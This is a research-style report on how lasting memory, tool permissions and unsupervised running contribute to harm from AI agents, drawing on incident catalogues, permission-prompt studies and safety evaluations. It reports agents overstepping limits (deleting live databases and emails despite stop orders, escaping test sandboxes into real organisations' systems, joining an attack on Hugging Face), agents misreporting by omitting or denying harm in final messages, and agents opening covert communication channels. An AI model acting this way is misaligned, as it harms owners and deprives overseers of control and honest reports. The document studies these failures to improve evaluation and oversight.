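An approval can remain in force long after the situation that justified it has passed. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. Among command-line users, 5% had a standing rule allowing every shell command. Another 43% had allowed a program such as Python, which can run almost anything.

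Suppose an owner lets an agent empty a test folder every night, and two months later a colleague starts keeping live data there. The same permission now lets the agent delete live data, and nothing prompts anyone to reconsider it. The power to delete is a matter of actuation. Continuity adds risk because circumstances can change during those two months without anyone checking. Assumptions can also become outdated, as when the agents in Kwon's experiment granted access to somebody who was no longer an administrator.

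Nobody seems to have measured how often outdated permissions cause harm, so the evidence for this mechanism is weaker than for late detection, even though standing permissions are clearly common.

### How people run agents in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is the most detailed study of how much freedom people give agents. Claude classified 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible.

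Claude also scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and Anthropic averaged the scores over groups of similar calls. Heartbeat checks on the health of computer systems scored 8.0 for autonomy but only 1.1 for risk. Autonomous cryptocurrency trading scored 7.7 for autonomy and 2.2 for risk. This suggests continuity adds little risk when the agent does nothing consequential.

That conclusion needs some qualification. The heartbeat group consisted of status monitoring, so if a check found a fault and the agent restarted a live service, the restart could well have counted in another group. Claude also judged each call separately. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, reading a forum post, saving a note and recommending a software version would each look harmless, but together they led to dangerous advice for the user. Anthropic says the scores are useful for comparing actions,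 not as precise measurements.

The 73% is an upper bound, because Claude sometimes labelled calls as having human involvement when they had none. People were involved in 67% of calls on the most complex tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest. The data come from one company's customers, end in early 2026, and give more weight to agents that make many calls.

In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a typical request to Claude Code set off about ten actions. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, an agent that took ten actions in each of 48 daily checks would do something irreversible about four times a day. Most such actions are as ordinary as sending an email, and routine checks probably involve fewer of them, but even a careful agent would take many irreversible actions over a month.

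Anthropic measured running time in Claude Code, where it could follow whole sessions. The median turn, from when Claude starts working until it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. Only the longest turns got longer. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell slightly.

In spring 2026, Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* put the 99.9th percentile of turn length at 94 minutes for the Claude Code users it could observe, compared with the earlier figure of 45 minutes. The two figures are not directly comparable because Jellyfish counted idle time and defined turns differently. The company sells software for measuring engineering work, and its customers may be unusual. In 83% of the longest turns, people were active for less than about a third of the time, partly because a turn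 ends by definition when the user steps in.

OpenAI's own staff probably show where heavy use of agents is heading. According to *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), the median employee who used the company's coding agent, Codex, on 11 June had it running for 2.5 hours that day. Employees at the 99th percentile ran several agents at once for a combined total of about 71 hours a day, nearly 88% more than in early April. Running times were much lower outside OpenAI.

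These figures still miss much of the least supervised work. Johnston and colleagues left out runs started by a script rather than a person. Anthropic also excluded non-interactive use from its June study, though it acknowledged that such use was a substantial share of activity. An agent scheduled to check a server at two in the morning could be missing from both.

### Long runs that do little

Running for longer does not by itself make an agent more dangerous. The agent that waited for a reply from Alex Turner took 98 actions in 22 minutes, but only the renamed account and the misdirected message changed anything outside it. Jellyfish Research found one agent that ran for over three hours because it was waiting for automated software tests to finish. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) also warn in *The Horizon Gap* against treating length as one property. They distinguish the number of steps a task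 needs from the amount of text a model can take in and from whether the system keeps a lasting memory.

Short steps can do serious damage when nobody questions them. In one run that Rahman and colleagues describe, an agent building a software project ran out of disk space and cleared the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment that had taken weeks of computation. The benchmark scored the run as solved, so an owner who looked only at the result would have learned of the loss later, if at all.

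Both observations fit the formula for expected harm. Doubling the running time doubles the risk if it doubles the number of consequential actions, but adds almost no risk if the agent spends the extra time waiting. A slow, repeated error becomes much worse when nobody is watching, while deleting the only copy of some data does the same harm however long the agent runs afterwards. Hours of operation are therefore a poor measure of danger, and the number of consequential actions between effective reviews would be a better one.

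This measure also has a weakness, because it counts reading as harmless. An agent that can remember what it reads may act on it later, so a check that changes only its memory may still be the first step towards harm. Continuity alone probably adds little risk, but it can add a great deal to an agent that already has memory and powerful tools.

### Can somebody who is watching stop it?

When a deletion takes seconds, a person can prevent it only by refusing permission beforehand. Anthropic tested how reliably people do that. It hired 1,053 professional testers for what they believed was an ordinary coding study, and in each session it replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

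If a reviewer stopped 13.6% of serious errors in the hourly checks above, the chance of at least one in a month would fall only from 51% to 46%. The testers may have been unusually careless because they were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects. But in real use, people approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone does not prove that they have stopped reading the prompts, since most of the commands are presumably safe. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the tendency to stop reading them "approval fatigue".

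Watching an agent can work better when the harm takes minutes rather than seconds. In its February study, Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have switched from approving every step to checking in and correcting it. That can stop a slow, repeated error, but it becomes harder when there are many agents to follow. Almost 29% of OpenAI's Codex users ran five or more at once at some point in a single week.

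Owners also have fewer chances to step in when an agent works in the background. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* that an agent in a foreground conversation can ask for confirmation before it does something sensitive. Even owners who can see every tool call would struggle to keep up with the volume over weeks.

Software can check commands at any hour. Anthropic's auto mode, an automated check, blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the test with human reviewers, and did no worse in longer sessions. At that rate, the monthly chance of a serious error would be about 8%. But the test commands were clearly dangerous, and an outdated permission or a false note in memory may produce a command that looks normal.

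Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, and users of the two modes may have been doing different kinds of work. The comparison also gives no rate for sessions with neither safeguard, although 25% of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off.

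## Which factors appear in reported agent incidents?

Experiments with agents mostly use invented data and cause no real losses. Incident reports describe harm to real people and companies, so they might show which of the three factors matters most in practice. Researchers published three large catalogues of these reports in 2026, but none codes persistence, actuation and continuity separately, partly because the original reports seldom describe an agent's memory, permissions and supervision in enough detail.

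### How the catalogues choose incidents

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records from 2022 to early September 2026. The researchers searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, legal records and the press, and found 602 candidates before merging duplicates. Each record had to have a source they could open and a quotation establishing the event, and the event had to involve something specific to agents, such as tool use or delegated authority. In 336 of the records a generative system itself acted, and in 81 of those (24%) a real person or organisation suffered harm.

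The share of records involving real harm, 24%, depends heavily on who publishes. Of the 336 records, 242 are vulnerabilities that researchers disclosed or attacks they demonstrated, and only 3 of those involved real harm. The other 94 are accidents and attacks in actual use, and 78 of them involved real harm. One research website supplied 75 of the 336 records, none involving real harm, and leaving it out raises the share to 31%. Kumar and colleagues therefore warn against reading the 24% as a failure rate. They also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

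The second catalogue, ROGUE-AI, has a narrower inclusion rule. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, counted an event only if an agent built on a language model acted through a tool and the action caused harm or achieved an attacker's goal. They had AI agents search the web for events first reported between January 2025 and October 2026, then check each report against the most detailed source available. Of the 253 incidents they found, the agents confirmed 168 as reported and 76 after a correction, and found that two conflicted with their sources. AI models also labelled the incidents by setting, root cause, attacker and type of harm. The researchers used these labels, among other criteria, to exclude some incidents, such as those caused by a malicious owner, which left 199.

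The third catalogue, *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, draws on two public repositories, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. It contains 695 incidents from 2016 to 2026 in which a deployed agent failed in its dealings with people. Its broad definition of an agent includes chatbots and voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa. The researchers coded each incident for twelve kinds of failure and for low or high autonomy. They also checked a sample of 280 records their search had left out and found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, the search missed about 230 incidents, or a quarter of all those that belonged in the study.

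A different inclusion rule can produce a very different list. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. In each, an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention, and 25 involved both overreach and deception. This list would exclude an agent that deleted the wrong folder by mistake, although acting on the wrong target is the most common cause of real harm in ROGUE-AI.

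### Tools, memory and supervision in the records

| | Agent Incident Registry | ROGUE-AI | *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 487 | 199 | 695 |
| Actuation | Whether the agent acted, but not which tools it had | Required for inclusion | Not coded |
| Persistence | Only where memory was directly involved in the failure | Not coded | Not coded, though one category covers drift over time |
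| Continuity | Four levels of autonomy, but not running time | Not coded, except as a missing confirmation | Low or high autonomy, but not running time |

The registry has a field for tool access, but it is marked "unknown" in all 487 records. The registry does record who took the harmful step. Of the 184 records with real harm, the agent acted in 124 and the AI system was the target in 29. In the other 31, about a sixth, a person acted on what the system had produced, even though the registry is devoted to agents.

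Memory has the poorest coverage. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* considered coding persistence, background execution and the scope of an agent's actions, but found that reports rarely document them consistently enough. Its nearest category to memory is behaviour that drifts over repeated interaction, with 56 of the 695 incidents. One is Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which became abusive within sixteen hours of its release as it adapted to its users' messages. The 56 incidents do not measure memory's share, because an incident in which an agent acted once on a false note in its memory would probably appear under another heading, such as an undetected failure. ROGUE-AI groups harmful text in an agent's memory with harmful text in emails and web pages, under "untrusted instruction".

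The registry's evidence on supervision is weaker than it first looks, because the mix of records differs between levels of autonomy. The share of records with real harm is 8% for assistants, 8% for systems that need approval, 24% for semi-autonomous systems and 54% for fully autonomous ones. But disclosures and demonstrations, which rarely harm anyone, make up 92% of the records on assistants and only 44% of those on fully autonomous systems. When Kumar and colleagues recalculated the shares for the full registry as if every level had the same mix, they got 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, without the steep rise.

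That calculation does not rule out autonomy as a source of risk either. If autonomous agents cause more accidents, they will also have more accident records, so adjusting for the type of record removes part of that effect. The registry cannot show whether autonomy raises risk without data on how many agents of each kind were in use.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* classes 453 incidents as low autonomy and 242 as high. In 60 incidents, somebody could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it before it took effect. Of these, 54 were at high autonomy, which is 22% of the high-autonomy incidents, compared with 1% of the others. The difference fits the argument that people have less time to intervene when agents run unattended, although the researchers draw no conclusion from the size of such differences. "High autonomy" is also a broad label that covers both a user who approves a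 plan before the agent starts and a user who sees only a summary afterwards.

### Attacks in demonstrations, accidents in practice

The most common root cause in ROGUE-AI is an untrusted instruction, which is how prompt injection works. It accounts for 82 of the 199 incidents, or 41%. Unchecked authority and goal overreach follow with 27 each, and acting on the wrong target with 25.

Of the 72 incidents that caused harm in actual use, only two were prompt injections, and 62 had no attacker. Prompt injection dominates the full catalogue because researchers demonstrate it so often. It accounts for 76 of the 89 attacks that they showed to work on commercial products. It could still be a serious risk, since criminals may adopt it later and victims may not notice that an agent has leaked their data.

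In the 72 cases of real harm, the leading causes were a wrong target (23) and unchecked authority (21), and the most common result was lost data (32). Actuation seems to be the leading factor, although the labels do not separate it from continuity. "Unchecked authority" covers both agents whose permissions were too broad (actuation) and agents that nobody had to approve (continuity).

Incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 between January and October 2026, while those with an attacker rose from 50 to 59. Growing use of agents and growing press interest could both explain much of the increase. The published counts imply that about 27 of the 90 incidents without an attacker happened in developers' own evaluations rather than in ordinary use.

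Wang, Alam and colleagues tested the causes given in incident reports. They built 108 simulations of 96 incidents, nearly all with a control that removed the hazard identified in the report. Five current models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of sessions without it. The median session lasted between 3 and 12 turns, depending on the model, so many of these failures do not require a long run.

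The simulations provide less evidence about failures that depend on a long history. Twelve of them never reproduced the harm, even with older models and after repairs. Seven of the twelve were deletions or cloud operations whose reports included little of the earlier conversation, where a lost instruction or false assumption would appear.

### Coding individual incidents

In a single case, we can ask whether the harm would still have happened without one of the factors, which the catalogues cannot answer. The table marks an answer "firm" if the known facts nearly settle it and "uncertain" if it depends on unpublished facts.

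| Incident | Without lasting memory? | Without the permission? | With someone watching? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer Yue's inbox, February 2026 | Probably not, if the agent had kept its rule (uncertain) | No (firm) | Yes, because Yue was watching (firm) |
| Replit's database deletion, July 2025 | Probably (uncertain) | No (firm) | Possibly (uncertain) |
| Amazon's Kiro outage, December 2025 | Probably (uncertain) | No (firm) | Probably not (uncertain) |
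| Claude's vending business, 2025 | Possibly (uncertain) | No (firm) | Probably not (uncertain) |
| Swedish television edit, October 2026 | Unknown | No, if an agent did it (firm) | Unknown |

Answers about monitoring are mostly uncertain because they depend heavily on the reviewer. When Wang, Alam and colleagues added a simulated user who approved only actions that the task called for, none of the 135 sessions caused harm. Anthropic's test of permission prompts showed that real reviewers are far less reliable.

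**Summer Yue's inbox.** Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until told. According to Yue's explanation, reproduced in Willison (2026), this had worked on a small test inbox, but the real one was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost the original instruction. It then began deleting old mail in bulk. Yue saw this on a phone and sent four messages in about three minutes, the last being "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent continued until Yue ran to the computer hosting it and ended the process.

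Accounts of the damage differ. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports the loss of hundreds of emails, and *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* reports that more than 200 were "irreversibly deleted". AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) mentions only an attempt to delete them. One of the agent's commands included a note about putting mail in the trash, where people can usually recover it for a while, so the permanent loss may have been smaller than the headlines suggested.

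Without permission to delete, the agent could only have made suggestions. The role of memory is less certain, because the evidence is Yue's own diagnosis and nobody has published the summary that the agent worked from. The diagnosis is plausible, since Chen's experiments produced the same failure and pinning the rule prevented it. If it is right, the agent needed better memory rather than no memory. Yue's attention made no difference because the messages did not interrupt the run, so the agent still had continuity, as defined here, while Yue was watching.

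**Replit.** In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the live database of a business called SaaStr during a code freeze. SaaStr's founder had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing during the freeze. According to Wang, Alam and colleagues, the agent held credentials for the live system, and development and the live site used the same database. In their simulation, current models deleted the live records in about half of the sessions. The models deleted no live records in 15 control sessions that used a temporary database. This supports the firm judgement about permission.

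The simulated agent started with no history and had the freeze in its instructions, so this kind of harm does not require lasting memory. The original agent had a longer history, though, and may have lost track of the freeze. A reviewer might not have prevented the harm, because the step that caused it in the simulation was running the project's own tests, which many programmers would readily approve.

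**Amazon's Kiro.** *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* describes how an engineer at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, assigned the coding agent Kiro to fix a bug. The agent inherited the engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass the usual two-person approval. It decided to delete and recreate the environment, and an AWS service in mainland China went down for about 13 hours. Amazon blames misconfigured access controls rather than the agent, according to coverage that Wang, Alam and colleagues cite. Both explanations imply that narrower access would have prevented the outage.

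A second person would probably have questioned the plan, and nothing in the published account suggests that memory played a part. But the reports may omit something from the original session that led Kiro to its decision. Wang, Alam and colleagues simulated an agent deleting and recreating an environment, and in 30 runs with GPT-5.6-luna, the model never caused the harm.

**Claude's vending business.** Over three weeks, customers of an office vending business run by an Anthropic Claude agent talked it into cutting prices to zero and giving away stock. The agent also bought a live fish. The business went broke, though the losses were small. The agent needed control over prices and purchases to do this. The people present throughout were customers, who gained from every concession. An owner who checked the prices every few days would probably have stepped in.

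Earlier concessions may have made later ones easier, in which case the agent's accumulated history contributed to the losses. But the same customers could have persuaded the agent again each day even if it had forgotten everything overnight. Someone would have to run the business both with and without memory between days to find out whether the history contributed.

The Swedish case listed earlier among the irreversible deletions probably was not an agent incident. The newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had deleted the finished second series of *The Challenge Sverige*. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that the broadcaster, TV4, investigated and found human error with no AI involved. The claim was disputed from the start. The page title of Euronews' *Did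 an AI agent delete an entire season of a Swedish reality* (2026) refers to "disputed AI claims", and Tom's Hardware mentioned the agent in its headline and TV4's denial in the text.

TV4 commissioned the series, so its investigation was not independent, but the opposing claim comes from a newspaper's unnamed sources. Wang, Alam and colleagues count the story as one of the two that their sources contradicted. Whoever deleted the edit, the mistake led to months of extra work because a backup had failed. The raw footage survived, and TV4 has postponed the series to 2027.

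### Why incident shares are not risk shares

Every answer in the permission column is "no", but the definition of an incident guarantees that result, as with the scoring in FORGE-BENCH. People reported these cases because an agent supposedly acted through a tool, and Wang, Alam and colleagues required such an action for all 199 of their cases.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* uses a broader definition, so it also includes 54 cases of unhealthy dependence, 49 of them at low autonomy. In two cases, a person died by suicide after weeks or months of conversation with a companion chatbot. This kind of harm does not require tools. It built up over time, so memory may have contributed, but the study did not code whether the chatbots had memory.

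Nobody knows how many agents have each factor, which makes it impossible to turn shares of incidents into risks. Let s be the share of incidents in which a factor was present, and e the share of all use in which it was present. If people report every incident equally often, the risk with the factor divided by the risk without it is

RR = [s / (1 − s)] / [e / (1 − e)].

In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, 242 of 695 incidents involved high autonomy (s = 34.8%). If 10% of use was at high autonomy, such use was almost five times as risky as other use (RR = 4.8), but if 60% was, it was safer (RR = 0.36). The share of use at high autonomy must have changed a great deal over the decade the study covers, and the high-autonomy incidents are mostly from the later years.

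People also report some kinds of incident more often than others. They notice a missing database within minutes, and it makes a good story, but they may never notice a false note in an agent's memory that slightly worsens a hundred decisions. Suppose agents cause 100 sudden losses and 100 slow ones, and half of the sudden losses but only 2% of the slow ones become public. A catalogue of public incidents would then contain 50 sudden losses and 2 slow ones, which would make errors in memory seem far less harmful than they are.

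Agents can add to this bias by omitting or denying harm when they report to their owners. In the simulations by Wang, Alam and colleagues, Gemini 3.5 Flash did this in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 18 of 49. An owner who was away and read only that message would not know of any harm to report. Incident counts therefore probably understate the harm from continuity as well as from memory.

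Even organisations that keep full records can be slow to notice incidents. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' real systems. SecurityWeek reports that a fourth case, from January, surfaced only in August. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found agents had exceeded the limits of its tests in 10 of 122 runs, and that it had no purpose-built system to monitor the runs in real time.

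Such disclosures also make the companies that publish them look worse, because a developer that published nothing about its tests would have fewer recorded incidents. Products from Anthropic appear in 53 of the incidents that Wang, Alam and colleagues collected, and products from OpenAI appear in 50. These counts include incidents from the two companies' own evaluations.

Counting incidents also ignores their size. In July 2026, about 700 agents from an OpenAI evaluation joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. ROGUE-AI counts this as one incident, the same as the one involving Yue's inbox. If a few events cause most of the damage, the factors behind them matter far more than those behind a typical incident.

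Past incidents are weak evidence about catastrophic ones. None of the coded cases came close to a catastrophe, and a catastrophe might not resemble them. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds and needed no memory, whereas a harmful project that had to stay hidden for months would depend heavily on both persistence and continuity. The record also goes out of date quickly. Five current models did no harm in 51 simulations, but older or weaker models produced the harm in 23 of those simulations, run unchanged. Newer models no longer make some of the reported mistakes, but they can carry out longer and more complicated tasks, and the catalogues contain few examples of such tasks going wrong.

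## Do current evaluations test the factors separately?

Most evaluators choose one set-up and report one failure rate for it. They could switch persistence, actuation and continuity on and off separately, because they decide what an agent can use, how often to run it and what counts as a failure. Unlike people who study incident records, they also know how many of their agents have each factor.

### What evaluators let an agent use

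A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could do something that would enable severe harm, such as breaking into a protected network, usually before the model is released. Evaluators try to give the model every advantage, because a model that fails even then is unlikely to succeed in ordinary use. They look for a harness that suits it, supply good tools and often switch off safeguards. AISI, for example, asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds to its general releases.

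A failed attempt is reassuring only about what the agent can do with the affordances it had. An agent that fails in a fresh, hour-long session might succeed if given a week, or notes from a hundred earlier attempts.

Such tests often give agents no memory between runs. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organization launches six independent runs of each software task, so an agent cannot use in one run what it learned in another. Each run also has time and token limits.

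Other tests are short too. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) audited 102 evaluations of agent safety, 26 of which publish at least some step-by-step records. Those of the 26 that state a turn limit set it between 15 and 150. An OpenClaw agent on its default half-hourly check would use 150 turns in about three days, even at one turn per check.

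Evaluators have found it hard to control whether an agent's actions reach live systems. Bouke also audited 22 incidents, 12 of which happened during evaluations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in the four cases of unauthorised access by Claude models, Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. The table shows these and other tests of models from the three leading developers.

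| Model | Test | Intended reach | What the agents reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | Four cyber tests built by an outside partner | A simulation without internet access | Real systems of other organisations |
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | AISI's cyber test | The open internet as well as the simulation | Real people and organisations, in 9 of 43 runs |
| OpenAI agents | A test of hacking ability | An isolated environment | Hugging Face's live systems |
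| Gemini (Google) | A cyber test by the company Irregular | An isolated environment | Three real targets, and the model stopped each time it recognised one as real |

These tests were recorded because something went wrong, so they do not show how often a sandbox leaks. Bouke's record also has no column for lasting memory or running time. But the tests do show that an evaluator can be mistaken about the actuation setting. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed the ones containing the fourth case.

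About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents used an improvised message board where they could read what others had found, which gave them something close to a shared memory. Seven of Bouke's 22 incidents involved several agents, and in all seven the agents communicated through a channel the environment was not meant to provide. A test that is supposed to run without persistence therefore has to check that the agents have not created it themselves.

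### Time horizon measures difficulty

The calculation behind METR's time horizon shows why it does not measure how long an agent can run alone. METR pays skilled people to do most of its tasks and uses the time they need as the measure of difficulty. It then fits a curve to the agent's results, which amounts to

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time for the task, β is the steepness of the curve, and h is the 50% time horizon, since P is one half when t equals h.

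The agent's own running time does not appear in the formula. Repetition does not count either, because METR treats a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. An OpenClaw agent makes 1,440 half-hourly checks in 30 days. If a person would need five minutes for each check, each is a five-minute task on METR's scale, although the owner bears the risk of the whole month.

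The time horizon also measures success rather than harm, so a run counts as a failure whether the agent gives up or deletes the wrong database.

The time-horizon scale is uneven even as a measure of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) put the error bars at roughly a factor of two in each direction. It also found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software and research tasks.

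METR's earlier set of tasks was unreliable above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The new set tests difficult work better, but a long task is still different from a long period without supervision.

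### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Developers use capability tests, among other evidence, to argue that the risk from their models is low. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument about misalignment on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Anthropic considers reversible and irreversible threats separately, which comes close to grading actuation, but none of the eight claims is about how much risk lasting memory or unattended running adds.

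Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm had been low in July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, more than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was fairly light and relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but made no redactions.

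If a model cannot carry out a catastrophic plan even with all three factors present, there is little need to ask which factor matters most. This argument from limited capability covers all eight combinations of the factors, as long as the tests were hard enough and the agents well equipped. Once a model can carry out such a plan, safety depends on what it tends to do and on what the harness allows, so the factors have to be tested separately.

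That point may be close. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on the model's capabilities. METR still thought it unlikely that the model could fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

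A correct conclusion can also rest on poor evidence. Anthropic argued in its February report that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In May, METR (2026) agreed, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. That evidence included a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Later evidence, including METR's own evaluations, persuaded METR.

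Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the whole field lacks settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might undermine human control. Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their underlying evidence as they can. For the three factors, that would have to include the settings of each test as well as its result.

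### What 102 evaluations record

Bouke's audit shows how far evaluators are from publishing this. It covers incidents and evaluations from January 2025 to September 2026 and treats both as a series of attempts. At each attempt, the agent may complete the task, stop safely, overstep its limits or carry on. The chance of overstepping at a given attempt is

e = a × b,

where a is the chance that the agent tries something outside its limits, and b is the chance that the environment lets it succeed. Instructions and training mostly affect a, while permissions and isolation mostly affect b.

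Of the 102 evaluations, 87 recorded whether the agent overstepped its limits or broke the task's specification, but only 26 counted a safe stop as a separate outcome. Only 11 clearly distinguished blocked attempts from successful ones, and another 12 did so in part. The other 79 cannot show whether a low failure rate is due to a careful agent or a strong sandbox. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* reports that, with one model, agents attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs but carried them out in 41%.

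Current evaluations do not test continuity any better. In 79 evaluations, an agent that ran out of time or turns got the same score as one that failed, so the results do not show what it would have done with more time or turns. Evaluators measured attempts in 17 different units, from tool calls to minutes, and 90 evaluations did not state whether the agent knew its limit. Bouke's form has no question about lasting memory. It records "persistence", but there the word means that an agent keeps trying.

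The audit has weaknesses. Bouke chose questions that suit the model, and a second coder often disagreed with the first on details. In a sample of 30, the two agreed on the unit of attempt in only half the cases. But resolving every doubtful answer in the evaluators' favour raised the number of evaluations that counted safe stops only from 26 to 38, or to 44 on the loosest reading.

Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, catalogued 40 benchmarks and sorted the risks they test into ten categories. One category, "memory and state", includes both planted memories and rules lost in compaction. Li, Fung and colleagues found that the benchmarks cover a broad range of risks, but mostly in sandboxes, and that they test threats from outside much more than failures that arise within the agent. Losing a rule in compaction is a failure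 within the agent.

Li and colleagues also ran twelve models on four benchmarks to see whether the benchmarks ranked the models alike. They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 if all rankings are identical. W was 0.10, lower than the 0.25 that four unrelated rankings would average. A model that looks safe on one benchmark may therefore look unsafe on another. The benchmarks covered harmful requests, prompt injection and misaligned goals but not memory, so nobody yet knows whether memory benchmarks would agree any better.

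### "Agents of Chaos"

Some tests give agents persistence, actuation and continuity all at once. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues gave each agent its own virtual machine with persistent storage, an email account, a command line and scheduled jobs, and connected it to a chat server. Four of the six named agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty researchers spent two weeks attacking the agents in ways they chose themselves. They found at least ten significant security breaches and reported eleven cases, along with some failed attacks.

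In one case, a researcher who was not the owner told the agent Ash a secret by email and later asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so after some pressure it reset its entire local email account and reported that the secret was gone. The owner could not use the account until he reinstalled it, and the message was still on the provider's server. Another agent refused to reveal a social security number when asked for it directly, but disclosed it when asked for the full email. In a third case, an agent gave a stranger a list of 124 emails.

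No agent in these cases faced the same request without memory, without tools or with its owner watching, so we can only guess how much each factor contributed. Ash seems to have needed the command line to reset the account, but not memory from an earlier session. Memory probably mattered the next day, when the owner asked for a summary of the previous day and Ash published a description of the affair that mentioned the existence of the secret.

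The trial therefore covers only one of the eight combinations, and it does not give a failure rate even for that one. The researchers looked for attacks that worked and changed their approach as they went, so their success rate would mainly measure their skill. They say they did not aim to estimate rates, since a single example is enough to prove a weakness exists. Continuity was also only partly present, because people still triggered most of the agents' actions.

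### A test with eight conditions

A test that could assign shares would run the same model on the same tasks in all eight combinations, with settings along these lines:

| Factor | Off | On |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | The harness erases everything the agent wrote after each session | The agent's files carry over |
| Actuation | The agent can read everything but can only recommend changes | The agent can make the changes in a realistic copy of live systems |
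| Continuity | A reviewer starts each session and can stop any step | A timer starts each session and nobody looks until the end |

Each task would have to span several sessions, because lasting memory makes no difference within a single session. The operator's rules would stay in the prompt throughout, so that erasing the agent's memory would not also erase them. Chen and colleagues distinguish work that fits into one context, work that the harness carries beyond one context, and work that carries over between sessions. The persistence setting should change only the last of these, so compaction has to work the same way in all eight conditions.

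The test must not count only the agent's own actions as harm, because actuation would then always rank first, as happens in FORGE-BENCH. Evaluators could instead have a scripted user carry out some of the agent's recommendations and then compare the final state of the systems. The reviewer should also make realistic mistakes, because a reviewer who catches everything would make continuity look more important than it is.

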